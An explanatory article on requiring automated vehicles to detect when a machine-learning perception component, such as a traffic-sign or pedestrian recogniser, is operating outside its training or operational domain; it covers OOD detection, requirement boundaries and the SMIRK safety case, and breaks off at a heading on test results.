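# Requiring a system to detect when its machine-learning component is outside the domain of its training data

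## Why an ML component needs a check on where it is operating

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a machine whose behaviour engineers obtained from data instead of writing it out as rules, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. It can work very well on inputs that resemble its training data, but on other inputs its accuracy may fall a long way, usually without any outward sign. Safety engineers can therefore require the surrounding system to recognise when the ML component is operating outside the domain of its training data, and then to stop relying on its output. Sämann and Gross (2023) suggest in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* that this ability could become an important condition for certifying automated vehicles.

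### Programmed and learned components

Suppose a car must switch on its headlights when the light outside drops below a set level. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the sensor reading with that level. A reviewer can read the line and work out what the code will do for every reading the sensor can produce, including readings nobody has tested.

Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a 50 km/h sign looks like at dusk through a wet windscreen, so developers of software that reads traffic signs instead collect a training dataset of thousands of photographs, each with its correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's labels agree with the developers' labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review written for safety engineers,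 describes the training data as effectively an encoding of the requirements. Anything missing from the photographs is also missing from that encoding, and nothing in the code shows what is missing.

The photographs are a sample from a much larger set of images that the developers might have taken. The distribution of the data describes how likely each possible image was to be taken. If a team gathered its pictures on German roads in fine weather, an image of a clear German sign is likely and one of a snow-covered Chinese sign is almost impossible. The training domain is the region of possible inputs that the dataset covers. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlikely under the training data's distribution.

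Developers usually train a component on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. A score of 98% therefore estimates the component's accuracy only on new images from the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that the component will receive such images in operation. A car on a public road constantly encounters images that violate this assumption.

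Even a modest change in conditions can make a model less accurate. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran several leading sign-recognition models on the videos from which an Indian benchmark's still images were taken. The models lost 20 to 30 points on a 100-point measure of how well they find and label signs. The kinds of signs were the same, but continuous video also contains the blurred and half-hidden views that a collection of good stills leaves out. Sämann and Gross tested a larger change. They trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene, using 2,392 simulated images all set at dawn, then tested it on 13,921 images of night, fog, rain, winter and other conditions. It was drastically less accurate on these than on dawn images from other drives.

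### Three signs

The makers of a traffic-sign recogniser for cars sold in Europe might declare that it works on European public roads, by day and night, in dry weather, rain and light fog. These operating conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), and the makers' safety claims hold only inside it. Three encounters could each cause the recogniser to fail in a different way.

Suppose a car is shipped to China, which is outside its operational design domain (ODD). Traffic sign datasets are mostly regional. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 classes of sign in the best-known German dataset, 127 in a large Chinese one and 454 in its own worldwide collection. A recogniser trained on the German dataset has no label for many Chinese signs.

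However, the same paper also contains evidence that broad training data can prepare a component for a country that supplied none of it. Zhao and colleagues trained models on their worldwide collection after removing every image from China, and ResNet50, a standard image network, still labelled 92.6% of a Chinese test set correctly. Signs resemble one another across borders. But they had matched the Chinese labels to their common list of categories, so the result applies mostly to signs that look different from their counterparts elsewhere, and much less to signs that have no counterpart.

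A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, and the makers' claim covers it, but only a few training photographs show it. ResNet50 scored 92.6% on Zhao and colleagues' full test set but 83.8% on the categories with fewer than 40 test images, which were also the categories with few training images.

*A familiar sign in fog.* Here the recogniser has the right label on its list and plenty of examples behind it, all of them clear. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) acknowledges that all five sign datasets in its experiments, the best-known German one among them, came from sunny weather. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, measured what poor visibility can do to a classifier for seven German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean images. They imitated haze by mixing each pixel x with a fog colour C,

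x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC,

where ε sets the density of the haze: at 0 the image is unchanged, at 1 nothing but fog colour remains. They used five levels of ε up to 0.8, combined each with five levels of blur, and so obtained 25 versions of the test set. Accuracy stayed at 70% or more on 15 of them, lay between 40% and 70% on seven, and fell below 40% on three. Real fog thickens with distance and does not lie evenly over a picture, so these figures will not carry over exactly to a road. The size of the fall is still hard to dismiss.

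A model can make errors even on familiar inputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a 20 speed-limit sign that a model often misreads as 70, which could make a vehicle speed up when it should go slowly. Such a sign may be common, well lit and well represented in the training data. If so, the misreading is an in-distribution error, which a domain check will not catch.

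### Why the failure is silent

An ordinary fault monitor raises an alarm when a camera cable breaks, because the image disappears. But when the European recogniser processes a Chinese sign, it outputs the name of a real European sign, on time and in the correct format, so nothing downstream looks broken.

The reason lies in how a classifier produces its answer. The network computes a score z for each class on its list, and a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into numbers that behave like probabilities:

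p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The system then reports the class with the largest p, and engineers commonly read that p as the network's confidence. The values always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so no share remains for "none of these". If three signs have scores of 5, 2 and 1, the first gets a confidence of about 94%. If every score were 4 lower, as might happen with an image that matches nothing well, the first sign would still get 94%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

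Mishra and colleagues recorded such a case on Indian roads. Their system, which had a fixed list of 41 categories, gave the label "direction" at 89% confidence to a large decorative blue board that had the colour, shape and white lettering of a traffic sign but was not one. To suppress flicker, the system keeps a label once at least three of its last five readings agree with an average confidence above 60%. This feature improves accuracy on ordinary signs, but here it would have preserved the error. Across the whole test video of unusual and unlisted signs, classification accuracy was 37%, compared with 75% in dense city traffic. The earlier stage, which only locates signs, suffered much less, so the system kept finding things to label and mislabelling them.

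Low confidence can still be a useful warning. The system labelled two other unfamiliar boards in the same footage "direction" with only 50% and 52% confidence, and it correctly labelled another "unknown". A confidence threshold would have rejected the two doubtful labels but accepted the one for the blue board. A later section covers better scores for unfamiliarity.

The car also cannot count its mistakes on the road because, unlike test images, the images it captures there come without correct labels. Vardal and colleagues treat this lack of labels as the central difficulty in monitoring a component after deployment.

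### How inputs leave the training domain

Engineers describe the change between training and operation with two probabilities, p(x) and p(y|x), where x is the input, here an image, and y is its correct label. The first describes how often each image appears, and the second describes which label is correct for a given image.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Fog, for example, changes how the images look, but a 50 sign in fog still means 50. In a semantic shift, the labels change, and Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In their usage, a *label shift* introduces new classes while the old ones look the same, as when Chinese signs with no European equivalent appear. (Other authors use the term only for a change in how common each class is.) A *concept shift* changes p(y|x) but not p(x), as would happen if a government gave an existing sign a new legal meaning.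 A check that examines only images could not detect this, because the images would look the same as before.

The causes of a move outside the training domain are mostly ordinary. Hodge and colleagues list faults in the platform, such as a camera that begins to blur, a sensor mounting that wears and starts to vibrate, or a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system supplies Fahrenheit. Weather can exceed the worst that the designers planned for. Owners also take products to new places. An American car imported into Britain encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts. Conditions can even change within one journey, if a closed bridge sends the car through a tunnel. A single cause may also bring both kinds of shift, as when the car in China encounters new signs and new surroundings together.

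Biased sampling also belongs on the list, although it involves no change in the world. Some situations are too dangerous, expensive or rare to photograph in quantity, so the training data has gaps from the first day of operation. More data will narrow them, as the Chinese test suggests. But a team cannot train on situations it cannot photograph, and a wider declared ODD contains more such situations.

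### An official investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and a supervising driver, has a check of this general kind. Its "degradation detection" function is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer work properly and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nine crashes in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it reviewed failed to detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis was that a later update to the function might have affected three of the nine.

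NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had inhibited the system or that they had to step in. It asked Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

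NHTSA is investigating these concerns and has not found a defect. It has also not traced the crashes to gaps in the training data, and glare can hide a car from a camera even if the training data were good. The case is relevant here because NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's check recognised the conditions and warned the driver in time.

### What it means to capture a requirement

A requirement states what a system must achieve, in terms that someone can verify, but not how to achieve it. A loose example is "The vehicle shall recognise when its sign recogniser is operating outside the stated domain, and shall then stop acting on its output." A design choice is one way of meeting a requirement. Sämann and Gross, for instance, added a part to their network that tries to redraw the input image, and treated a poor copy as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. If that method works poorly, engineers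 can replace it and keep the requirement. If there is no written requirement, a later team can remove the check to save computing time without having to explain what now protects the driver.

Capturing a requirement means establishing that the system needs it, writing it down, and recording which hazard it addresses and how to test whether the system meets it. Hodge and colleagues place this work at the specification stage, before anyone trains a model. Developers start with what the whole vehicle must not do, work out how the ML component could contribute to it, and assign the component its share of the safety requirements. Starting early matters because an alarm is useful only if it leads to a response, whether a human takes over or the system switches to a fallback that does not rely on the ML component. These arrangements shape the vehicle's architecture and are hard to add at the end.

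Hodge and colleagues also insist on numerical requirements for the OOD detector, the component that flags operation outside the stated domain. Asking only for "a robust OOD detector" gives a developer no measurable target. They want the specification to set both a detection rate, the share of cases outside the domain that the detector flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of cases inside the domain that it flags. Both are needed because a detector could meet any detection rate by flagging everything, or any false alarm limit by flagging nothing.

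Even a detector with two excellent rates may reject correct answers. Vardal and colleagues point out that not every unfamiliar input is dangerous, and ResNet50 classified most of the Chinese signs correctly although its training data contained no Chinese images. An alarm for every sign in China would have rejected all of those correct classifications. How much that matters depends on where the requirement sets the boundary, and engineers disagree about whether it should follow the declared ODD, the training data or the inputs that the model gets right.

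## Which boundary the requirement should name

A requirement to recognise operation "outside the stated domain" is incomplete until it specifies which domain it means. This could be the operational design domain (ODD), the training domain or the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the trained model gives acceptable outputs. A careful team tries to make the three coincide by collecting data across the whole ODD and training until the model gets nearly all of it right, but some mismatch remains. A detector that catches every input outside one of these domains can therefore still accept inputs outside another.

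### How the three overlap

Hodge and colleagues draw the problem as nested regions. W contains everything a system could encounter. C, inside W, is the ODD. M, inside C, is the part of the ODD that the model has captured, and it has holes, labelled B. For the European sign recogniser, a Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign falls inside C but outside M. A sign falls into a hole B if the model never learned it because the developers had tuned the training for the best overall score. A car meant to drive itself anywhere has an ODD as large as W, so an ODD check would have nothing to detect.

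*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts dangerous inputs in nearly the same way, into ODD violations, OOD inputs that are still inside the ODD, and in-distribution errors. The two papers differ mainly in vocabulary. Hodge and colleagues also call the holes in B "OOD" with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues keep that term for inputs unlike the training data. The narrower usage is safer in a requirement, because a detector that compares images with the training data cannot be expected to flag a misread sign that looks like thousands of training photographs.

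Both diagrams are simplified. Dario and colleagues place the training domain inside the ODD because developers normally collect data to represent an ODD they have already declared, but they acknowledge that neither has to contain the other. In the set of aircraft landing images they used, only about 64% of the 12,212 training images met the ODD they had adopted. They also leave out correct outputs for inputs outside the ODD, because they hold that such inputs should never reach the model. The table below includes these cases. It uses the same European recogniser, whose ODD includes light fog but not snow, and assumes that most of its training images were taken in clear weather.

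| Input | Inside the ODD? | Inside the training domain? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sign in daylight, read correctly | yes | yes | yes |
| Common 20 sign, read as 70 | yes | yes | no |
| 50 sign in light fog, read correctly | yes | no | yes |
| Rare European sign, misread | yes | no | no |
| 50 sign in snow, read correctly; the dataset happens to include snow | no | yes | yes |
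| Chinese sign that resembles a European one, read correctly | no | no | yes |
| Chinese sign with no European counterpart, misread | no | no | no |

A perfect check of any boundary accepts the inputs marked "yes" in that boundary's column and rejects the rest. An ODD check therefore accepts both the misread 20 sign and the misread rare sign. A training-domain check rejects the rare sign, but it also rejects the foggy 50 sign, which the model read correctly, and still accepts the misread 20 sign. A model-scope check separates right answers from wrong ones in every row. It also accepts a Chinese sign in a country the makers have made no claims about, and engineers disagree about whether that is a merit.

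### Four requirements, written as sets

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, tried to turn the general wish for an OOD detector into requirements that a team can check. Let H be the set of inputs inside the ODD, K the set of inputs on which the neural network is certain of its prediction, and A the set that the detector accepts as in-distribution. Their four requirements are then:

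1. A ⊆ H. The detector accepts nothing from outside the ODD.
2. If the system is uncertain and reports "uncertain", that output counts as correct.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate stays below a limit ε.
4. A ⊆ K. The detector accepts nothing on which the network is uncertain.

The two middle requirements together keep the overall error rate below ε, because every output is either certain or uncertain, but they require nothing of the detector. Cheng and colleagues added the containment in K because an image can be close to the training data and still leave the network uncertain. Together, the two containments mean that A ⊆ H ∩ K. They don't require any particular relation between H and K, so a team can test each containment separately. The detector also doesn't have to output a measure of uncertainty, as long as the team can show that the network's error rate is below ε on the inputs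 the detector accepts.

None of these sets is the training domain, although the paper is about OOD detectors. H is the ODD, and K is close to the model scope. Cheng and colleagues do not want to rely on the network's own confidence to establish K, because a network can be overconfident. They propose checking whether the network is right about an image p and then running it on many slightly altered copies p + δ, where δ is a random disturbance no larger than some Δ. If K contains only the images that the network labels correctly and consistently under this test, K is the model scope minus a margin at its edge.

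Proving a containment for a neural network is rarely practical, so Cheng and colleagues recommend statistical tests on samples. A single accepted image from outside H is a counterexample. But the team needs images from outside H to look for one, and makers who exclude snow from the ODD may have collected none. The paper suggests that carmakers could first sell the cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners will use in all kinds of conditions, record data from that fleet for a year or so, and only later upgrade the cars to automated driving in a restricted ODD.

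As they stand, the four requirements have a gap. A detector can satisfy both containments by flagging everything, just as it can meet a detection rate that stands alone, because A is then empty and every set contains the empty set. A system that reports "uncertain" for every image satisfies the second requirement and never comes under the third. A recogniser that never reads a sign would therefore comply in full. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms:

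P(x ∉ A | x ∈ H ∩ K) ≤ α.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate must be conditioned on the same stated domain. Suppose the network is uncertain about 10% of the inputs inside the ODD. The detector has to reject all of them to stay within K. If another clause limited alarms inside the ODD to 5%, no detector could meet both limits.

### The case for catching wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should guard the model scope and that OOD detection is a poor substitute. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) for the true answer. The model scope is then

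D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and a perfect monitor raises an alarm exactly when x lies outside D_f. For any image with a known label, the definition leaves nothing to argue about.

The training domain is much harder to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, in steps. At one of the milder steps, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of the images correctly. The concept of a training distribution doesn't determine whether those images are inside it. They also cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images enclose. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

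Guérin and colleagues then measured how much protection a flawless OOD detector would give. They had assembled the test data themselves, so they knew which images were OOD and could simulate a detector that made no mistakes. They paired three image collections with nine sets of OOD images each and ran two network designs on every pair, which gave 54 scenarios. A third of the OOD sets showed classes that the network had no label for. Another third showed familiar classes after brightening, blurring or pixelation. The rest were adversarial attacks, which are images with almost invisible changes meant to make the network fail.

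In the scenarios with unknown classes, the flawless detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were all on in-distribution images. It caught a smaller share in the scenarios with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

The exact percentage depends on the mixture of inputs. Let q be the share of inputs from unknown classes, all of which the model gets wrong, and let e be its error rate on the other inputs. A flawless detector of unknown classes catches this fraction of all errors:

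q / (q + (1 − q)e).

If half the inputs are unknown and e is 5%, the detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% are unknown, as might happen on familiar roads, it catches 17%. A benchmark with many unfamiliar images makes OOD detection look more effective than it would be in ordinary driving, so the argument of Guérin and colleagues is likely to be stronger there than in their own experiments.

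They also compared six existing monitors across the 54 scenarios. One of them, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input only if the network's internal values fall within ranges recorded during training. It was clearly the best at catching errors, but not at recognising OOD images. A team that selects a detector by its published OOD scores could therefore choose the wrong one.

For the same reason, it helps slightly to fit the monitor only to training images that the network labels correctly. One of the networks Guérin and colleagues tested mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to the full set treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. When they left such images out, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

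Other researchers take similar positions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the model scope and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) keeps the term OOD but calls it a misnomer, since it is generally unclear which distribution to compare an input with. It proposes a definition based on whether engineers can rely on the model's predictions. One condition is that different plausible versions of the model give similar predictions for the input.

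### What a correct output is worth outside the tested domain

Guérin and colleagues' results all depend on labelled images, which a car on the road does not have. For this reason, Dario and colleagues call the model scope a purely theoretical notion.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, had already worked out what the lack of answers means for a safety argument. Their "target application scope" is another name for the ODD, and they assume that developers have tested the component on a representative sample from it. Outside lie infinitely many possible inputs, which nobody can sample representatively. The safety argument must therefore assume that the component fails on every one of them. If q is now the share of inputs from outside the tested domain and e the failure rate inside it, the probability p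 of a dangerous failure satisfies

p ≤ (1 − q)e + q.

The right-hand side matches the total error rate in the example of unknown classes, where the model was bound to fail on the share q. Here the developer has to assume that the model will fail on that share.

Kläs and colleagues apply the formula to a component that detects stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. They suppose that 0.05% of inputs come from outside the tested domain, for example because a car crosses into France or Germany redesigns the sign. The failure rate in testing must then be no higher than about 0.15%, instead of 0.2%, because untested inputs account for a quarter of the permitted risk. If the share of inputs from outside the domain, q, rose to 0.2%, the component would miss its target even with a perfect test result.

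ResNet50 did well on Chinese signs, which makes the assumption of certain failure look harsh, but Zhao and colleagues could show this only because they had a set of labelled Chinese images to test it on. Without such a test, a developer cannot show that a correct reading in a new country is more than luck. Hodge and colleagues also accept that a system may operate safely in unfamiliar conditions, but they note that a safety case written for one domain cannot guarantee that it will.

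A monitor that looks for wrong outputs has the same problem, because its detection rate also comes from tests inside the tested domain. If it reads the model's internal values or outputs, as most such monitors do, it has a further weakness, because anything that disturbs the network may also disturb the monitor. When the internal values look abnormal, engineers also cannot tell whether the image was strange or the network mishandled a normal one. Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitor" for checks that use only the input and perhaps other sensors. In their trial on runway images, a monitor that depended on the network missed most of the errors on corrupted images. A crude check of image properties such as brightness caught far more, but also raised many false alarms.

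So Guérin and colleagues are right about how to score a detector where labelled data exist. Their measure can't be computed without labels, so the requirement needs a boundary that engineers can locate without knowing the correct output.

### What each choice commits the developer to proving

If the requirement names the operational design domain (ODD), the developer must express every condition in it in terms the vehicle can sense, and show that the sensors detect those conditions reliably. This detector is the easiest of the three to defend because it consists mostly of explicit rules, which Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify. It is harder to show that the model performs well enough everywhere inside the ODD, since the detector will not react to any failure there.

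That proof also depends on how often each condition occurs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a model in an aircraft as

P(failure) = Σ_x 1_f(x) Pr(x),

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability of encountering x. Suppose a recogniser misreads 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in light fog. If fog appears in 2% of images, the overall error rate is about 1.4%. In a valley where fog appears in 30% of them, the rate is 6.7%, although the car has never left its ODD. Pai accordingly treats a careful description of these probabilities as a key part of defining the ODD.

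If the requirement names the training domain, the developer must show that the detector recognises inputs that nobody has collected. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, considers it feasible to detect inputs that differ from the ODD and the training data. Kläs and colleagues think developers should install such detectors, but doubt that anyone can justify a figure for how well a learned one works. Developers have a representative sample of inputs from inside the domain but not from outside it. They can therefore measure a detector's false-alarm rate and compare detectors on particular datasets, but they can't establish an absolute detection rate. For this reason, Kläs and colleagues treat these detectors as a last line of defence and leave them out of the calculation.

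Hodge and colleagues demand a numerical detection rate. That makes sense for named conditions, such as snow or a list of foreign signs, because a team can collect images of them. It does not make sense for "everything unlike the training data", because no set of images could represent all of that.

A learned detector also needs its own safety argument. Cheng and colleagues point out that it checks another component and so deserves more rigour than that component. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because they would have to be trained and assured separately and would need another ODD. The paper instead uses a deterministic procedure to construct a fixed region around the sampled data points, so the same data always produce the same boundary.

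If the requirement names the model scope, the developer must prove that the monitor catches this particular model's errors. Inside the tested domain, the developer can measure this in the ordinary way, but a good model makes few errors, so there is little evidence. In the stop-sign example, 100,000 test images yield about 200 failures. If the monitor catches 85 of them, its observed detection rate is 42.5%, but at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues require, the developer can claim only about 30%. As Guérin and colleagues observe, a different network will probably have a different scope and a different ideal monitor, so developers have to repeat the measurement whenever they retrain the model.

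### Why images cannot confirm "within Munich"

Cheng and colleagues show that a clear boundary can be useless to a detector. In their example, the makers of a recogniser declare that it works only in Munich. A street in Munich and a street in another German city may produce images with the same kinds of houses, cars and signs, so a detector that receives only images must treat both streets alike. It will either accept inputs from outside the ODD or raise false alarms in Munich. Better training cannot solve this, because the images don't contain the information needed to tell the cities apart.

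Cheng and colleagues conclude that the ODD should describe attributes visible in the data, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. The railway paper has a boundary of this kind, with limits on image brightness and on the position and angle of the part in the image. The makers should also ask why they chose Munich. If they chose it because all their training images came from there, the requirement ought to name whatever might look different elsewhere.

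When the place itself matters, for instance because a permit covers only one city, the solution is to check location with another sensor. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes a separate component that uses GPS to estimate the probability that a sign recogniser has left a region such as Germany. Unlike a learned detector, this check can be included in the safety calculation. Kläs and colleagues suppose that being abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope cases and that GPS catches 99% of those. The check then removes 49.5% of the untested share q, and by their formula the permitted failure rate in testing rises from 0.15% to about 0.17%. GPS cannot detect the other half of the cases, such as a redesigned German sign.

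### When to name more than one

One boundary can be enough where people control the conditions, which is rarely possible on public roads. In the railway example, experts limited the part's rotation to between −30° and +30° and its displacement to 5 mm. If the training images fill those ranges and the tested error rate is low enough for the hazard, an ODD check may cover everything that matters.

The requirement should also name the training domain when the ODD includes conditions that the developers know their data lacks, such as rare signs. It should also name the model scope when the error rate inside the tested domain is too high on its own. Under Kläs and colleagues' formula, a stop-sign component that fails on 0.21% of signs exceeds its 0.15% limit, but a monitor shown to catch 30% of all the component's failures would bring it within that limit.

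Separate boundaries also allow separate responses. Hodge and colleagues remark that a system may need to handle a blurred sign differently from one it has never seen. Slowing down gives the camera more time with the blurred sign, but it does not help with a type of sign missing from the list of labels. A single alarm for "outside the domain" would not distinguish the two cases.

However, each additional boundary brings its own false alarms. Three detectors that each reject 5% of usable inputs will together reject between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A requirement that names several boundaries should therefore set one limit on false alarms for all the detectors combined, since an unnecessary alarm is the same to the driver whichever detector raised it.

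## Deriving the requirement from a hazard analysis

Engineers can choose the right boundary for a detector only if they know what harm they want to prevent. They therefore start with a hazard, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and derive requirements for the whole system, then for the ML component, its detector and its training data.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole chain from hazard analysis to test results for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. This chain is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One of SMIRK's requirements concerns inputs unlike the training data, and the team built a detector to meet it and published the test results.

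### SOTIF and AMLAS

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A recogniser that fails to detect a person in fog has not malfunctioned, because every part works as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, sets out a process called SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", for hazards that arise from the limits of a function rather than from a fault.

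Under SOTIF, engineers analyse each risk in the specified function and look for conditions that could trigger it. If the system's expected response to those conditions is unacceptable, they change the function and update the requirements. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and repeat the cycle until the remaining risk is small enough.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as reducing the number of unsafe events, both those engineers know about and those they have yet to discover. It treats driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a major hazard, and argues that the SOTIF process should produce a requirement to include a detector, which it calls a supervisor. Strictly speaking, such a requirement prescribes a design,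 whereas SMIRK's requirement, which comes from an overlapping team, describes behaviour.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the ML part of a safety case. It takes the system safety requirements as given and covers the ML component in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The stages produce 34 pieces of evidence, from the description of the operating environment to a log of erroneous behaviour. Borg and colleagues used SOTIF to reach a first specification, then iterated through both SOTIF and AMLAS.

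The result still covers only part of a car's safety. *SMIRK*, the project's public code repository, maintained by the Swedish research institute RISE, limits the safety case to the problems that ML introduces and assumes that everything else complies with ISO 26262.

### From two hazards to two requirements

SMIRK's main safety requirement is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Write C for "a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" and B for "SMIRK brakes". The requirement then combines two conditions:

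C ⇒ B and B ⇒ C.

If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, it violates C ⇒ B. If it brakes for a traffic cone or for nothing, it violates B ⇒ C, and the team calls this ghost braking. At a workshop with all the participating organisations, the team rated each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone and how well the driver could still prevent the harm. It then wrote a separate requirement on the pedestrian recognition component for each hazard.

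| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | very high | high, possibly fatal |
| Driver's control | high, because the driver can brake | very low, because the driver cannot counteract the braking |
| Requirement on the ML component | SYS-ML-REQ1: identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision in under 4 seconds | SYS-ML-REQ2: reject false positives that do not resemble the training data |
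| Main numerical limits | at least 93% accuracy within 80 m; at most 7% missed within 50 m | at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m |

The hazard analysis determined which requirements SMIRK needed, but not how strict they should be. The team took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, checked that it was feasible and later tested it in the simulator. The 4 seconds came from an earlier braking system, and the team confirmed the figure by calculating braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 m in that time, which fits the 80 m range. Nobody calculated 93% or 7% from a tolerable number of injuries. In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues started from such a limit and worked backwards to the failure rate that testing had to show.

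The rating of ghost braking is also open to doubt. The most obvious danger of ghost braking is a rear-end collision, but SMIRK's ODD excludes all other traffic, so this danger should be much smaller there than on ordinary roads. The rating matters because the team accepted more missed pedestrians in return for less ghost braking.

### From the requirement to the data

The team kept the ODD as small as it could so that it could finish the safety case. SMIRK works on single-lane country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Each requirement on the component then led to requirements on the data. A matrix links SYS-ML-REQ2 to four of these:

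- Objects other than pedestrians must be of a type that may appear in the ODD.
- The images must include the full range of environmental conditions in the ODD.
- The data must represent genders fairly.
- The data must represent ages fairly.

This part of the chain has some weaknesses. The ODD summary allows no objects except the pedestrian, so it is unclear which other objects "may appear" in it. The team also required the data to contain both positive and negative examples, but the matrix has no column for that requirement, even though a detector that must reject non-pedestrians depends on it. Another requirement is that the data include every type of pedestrian found in the ODD. The matrix links it to SYS-ML-REQ1 but not to SYS-ML-REQ2, although the recogniser is not the only component that depends on this data.

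The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures and five simple geometric shapes. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes, and divided the figures and shapes among three datasets. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual and the cylinder. The internal test data introduced two other adults, the sphere and the cone. For the final verification, independent engineers used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

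The simulator contains only the objects that someone adds to it, so these shapes stand in for every animal, bin and road sign that a real car might encounter. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

### From the requirement to the detector

When the radar predicts a collision in under 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. If the network finds one, the image goes to the detector, an autoencoder that redraws the image much as Sämann and Gross's network did. The detector rejects the image if the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the detector would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. A rule engine then applies common-sense checks, such as whether the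 pedestrian is on the ground. SMIRK brakes only if confidence in the combined result is high enough.

Because of this order, the detector can only cancel sightings, not add them. If the recogniser misses a pedestrian because the scene is unfamiliar, the detector does not run. Pai places the requirement earlier, so that the pre-processing or the wider architecture must ensure that the ML component receives only inputs from its declared domain. A check at that point could at least report that the recogniser is working in conditions it was not built for.

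SMIRK's team came close to such a check when it first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone fills so little of the image that it barely changed the reconstruction error. The team therefore switched to the part of the image around the supposed pedestrian, stretched to a standard shape. The switch suited ghost braking, the hazard behind SYS-ML-REQ2, but it gave up a promising way to detect that the car had left its ODD. If the workshop had listed "the driver relies on SMIRK after dark" as a hazard, the analysis might have led to a second detector for the whole image.

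Two further design decisions limit the detector, and neither appears in SYS-ML-REQ2. The detector could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating that object as an anomaly, whatever later images show. This stops a cone from being accepted as a pedestrian on the next image, but if the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once, SMIRK may not brake for that person for the rest of the encounter.

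### What the tests found

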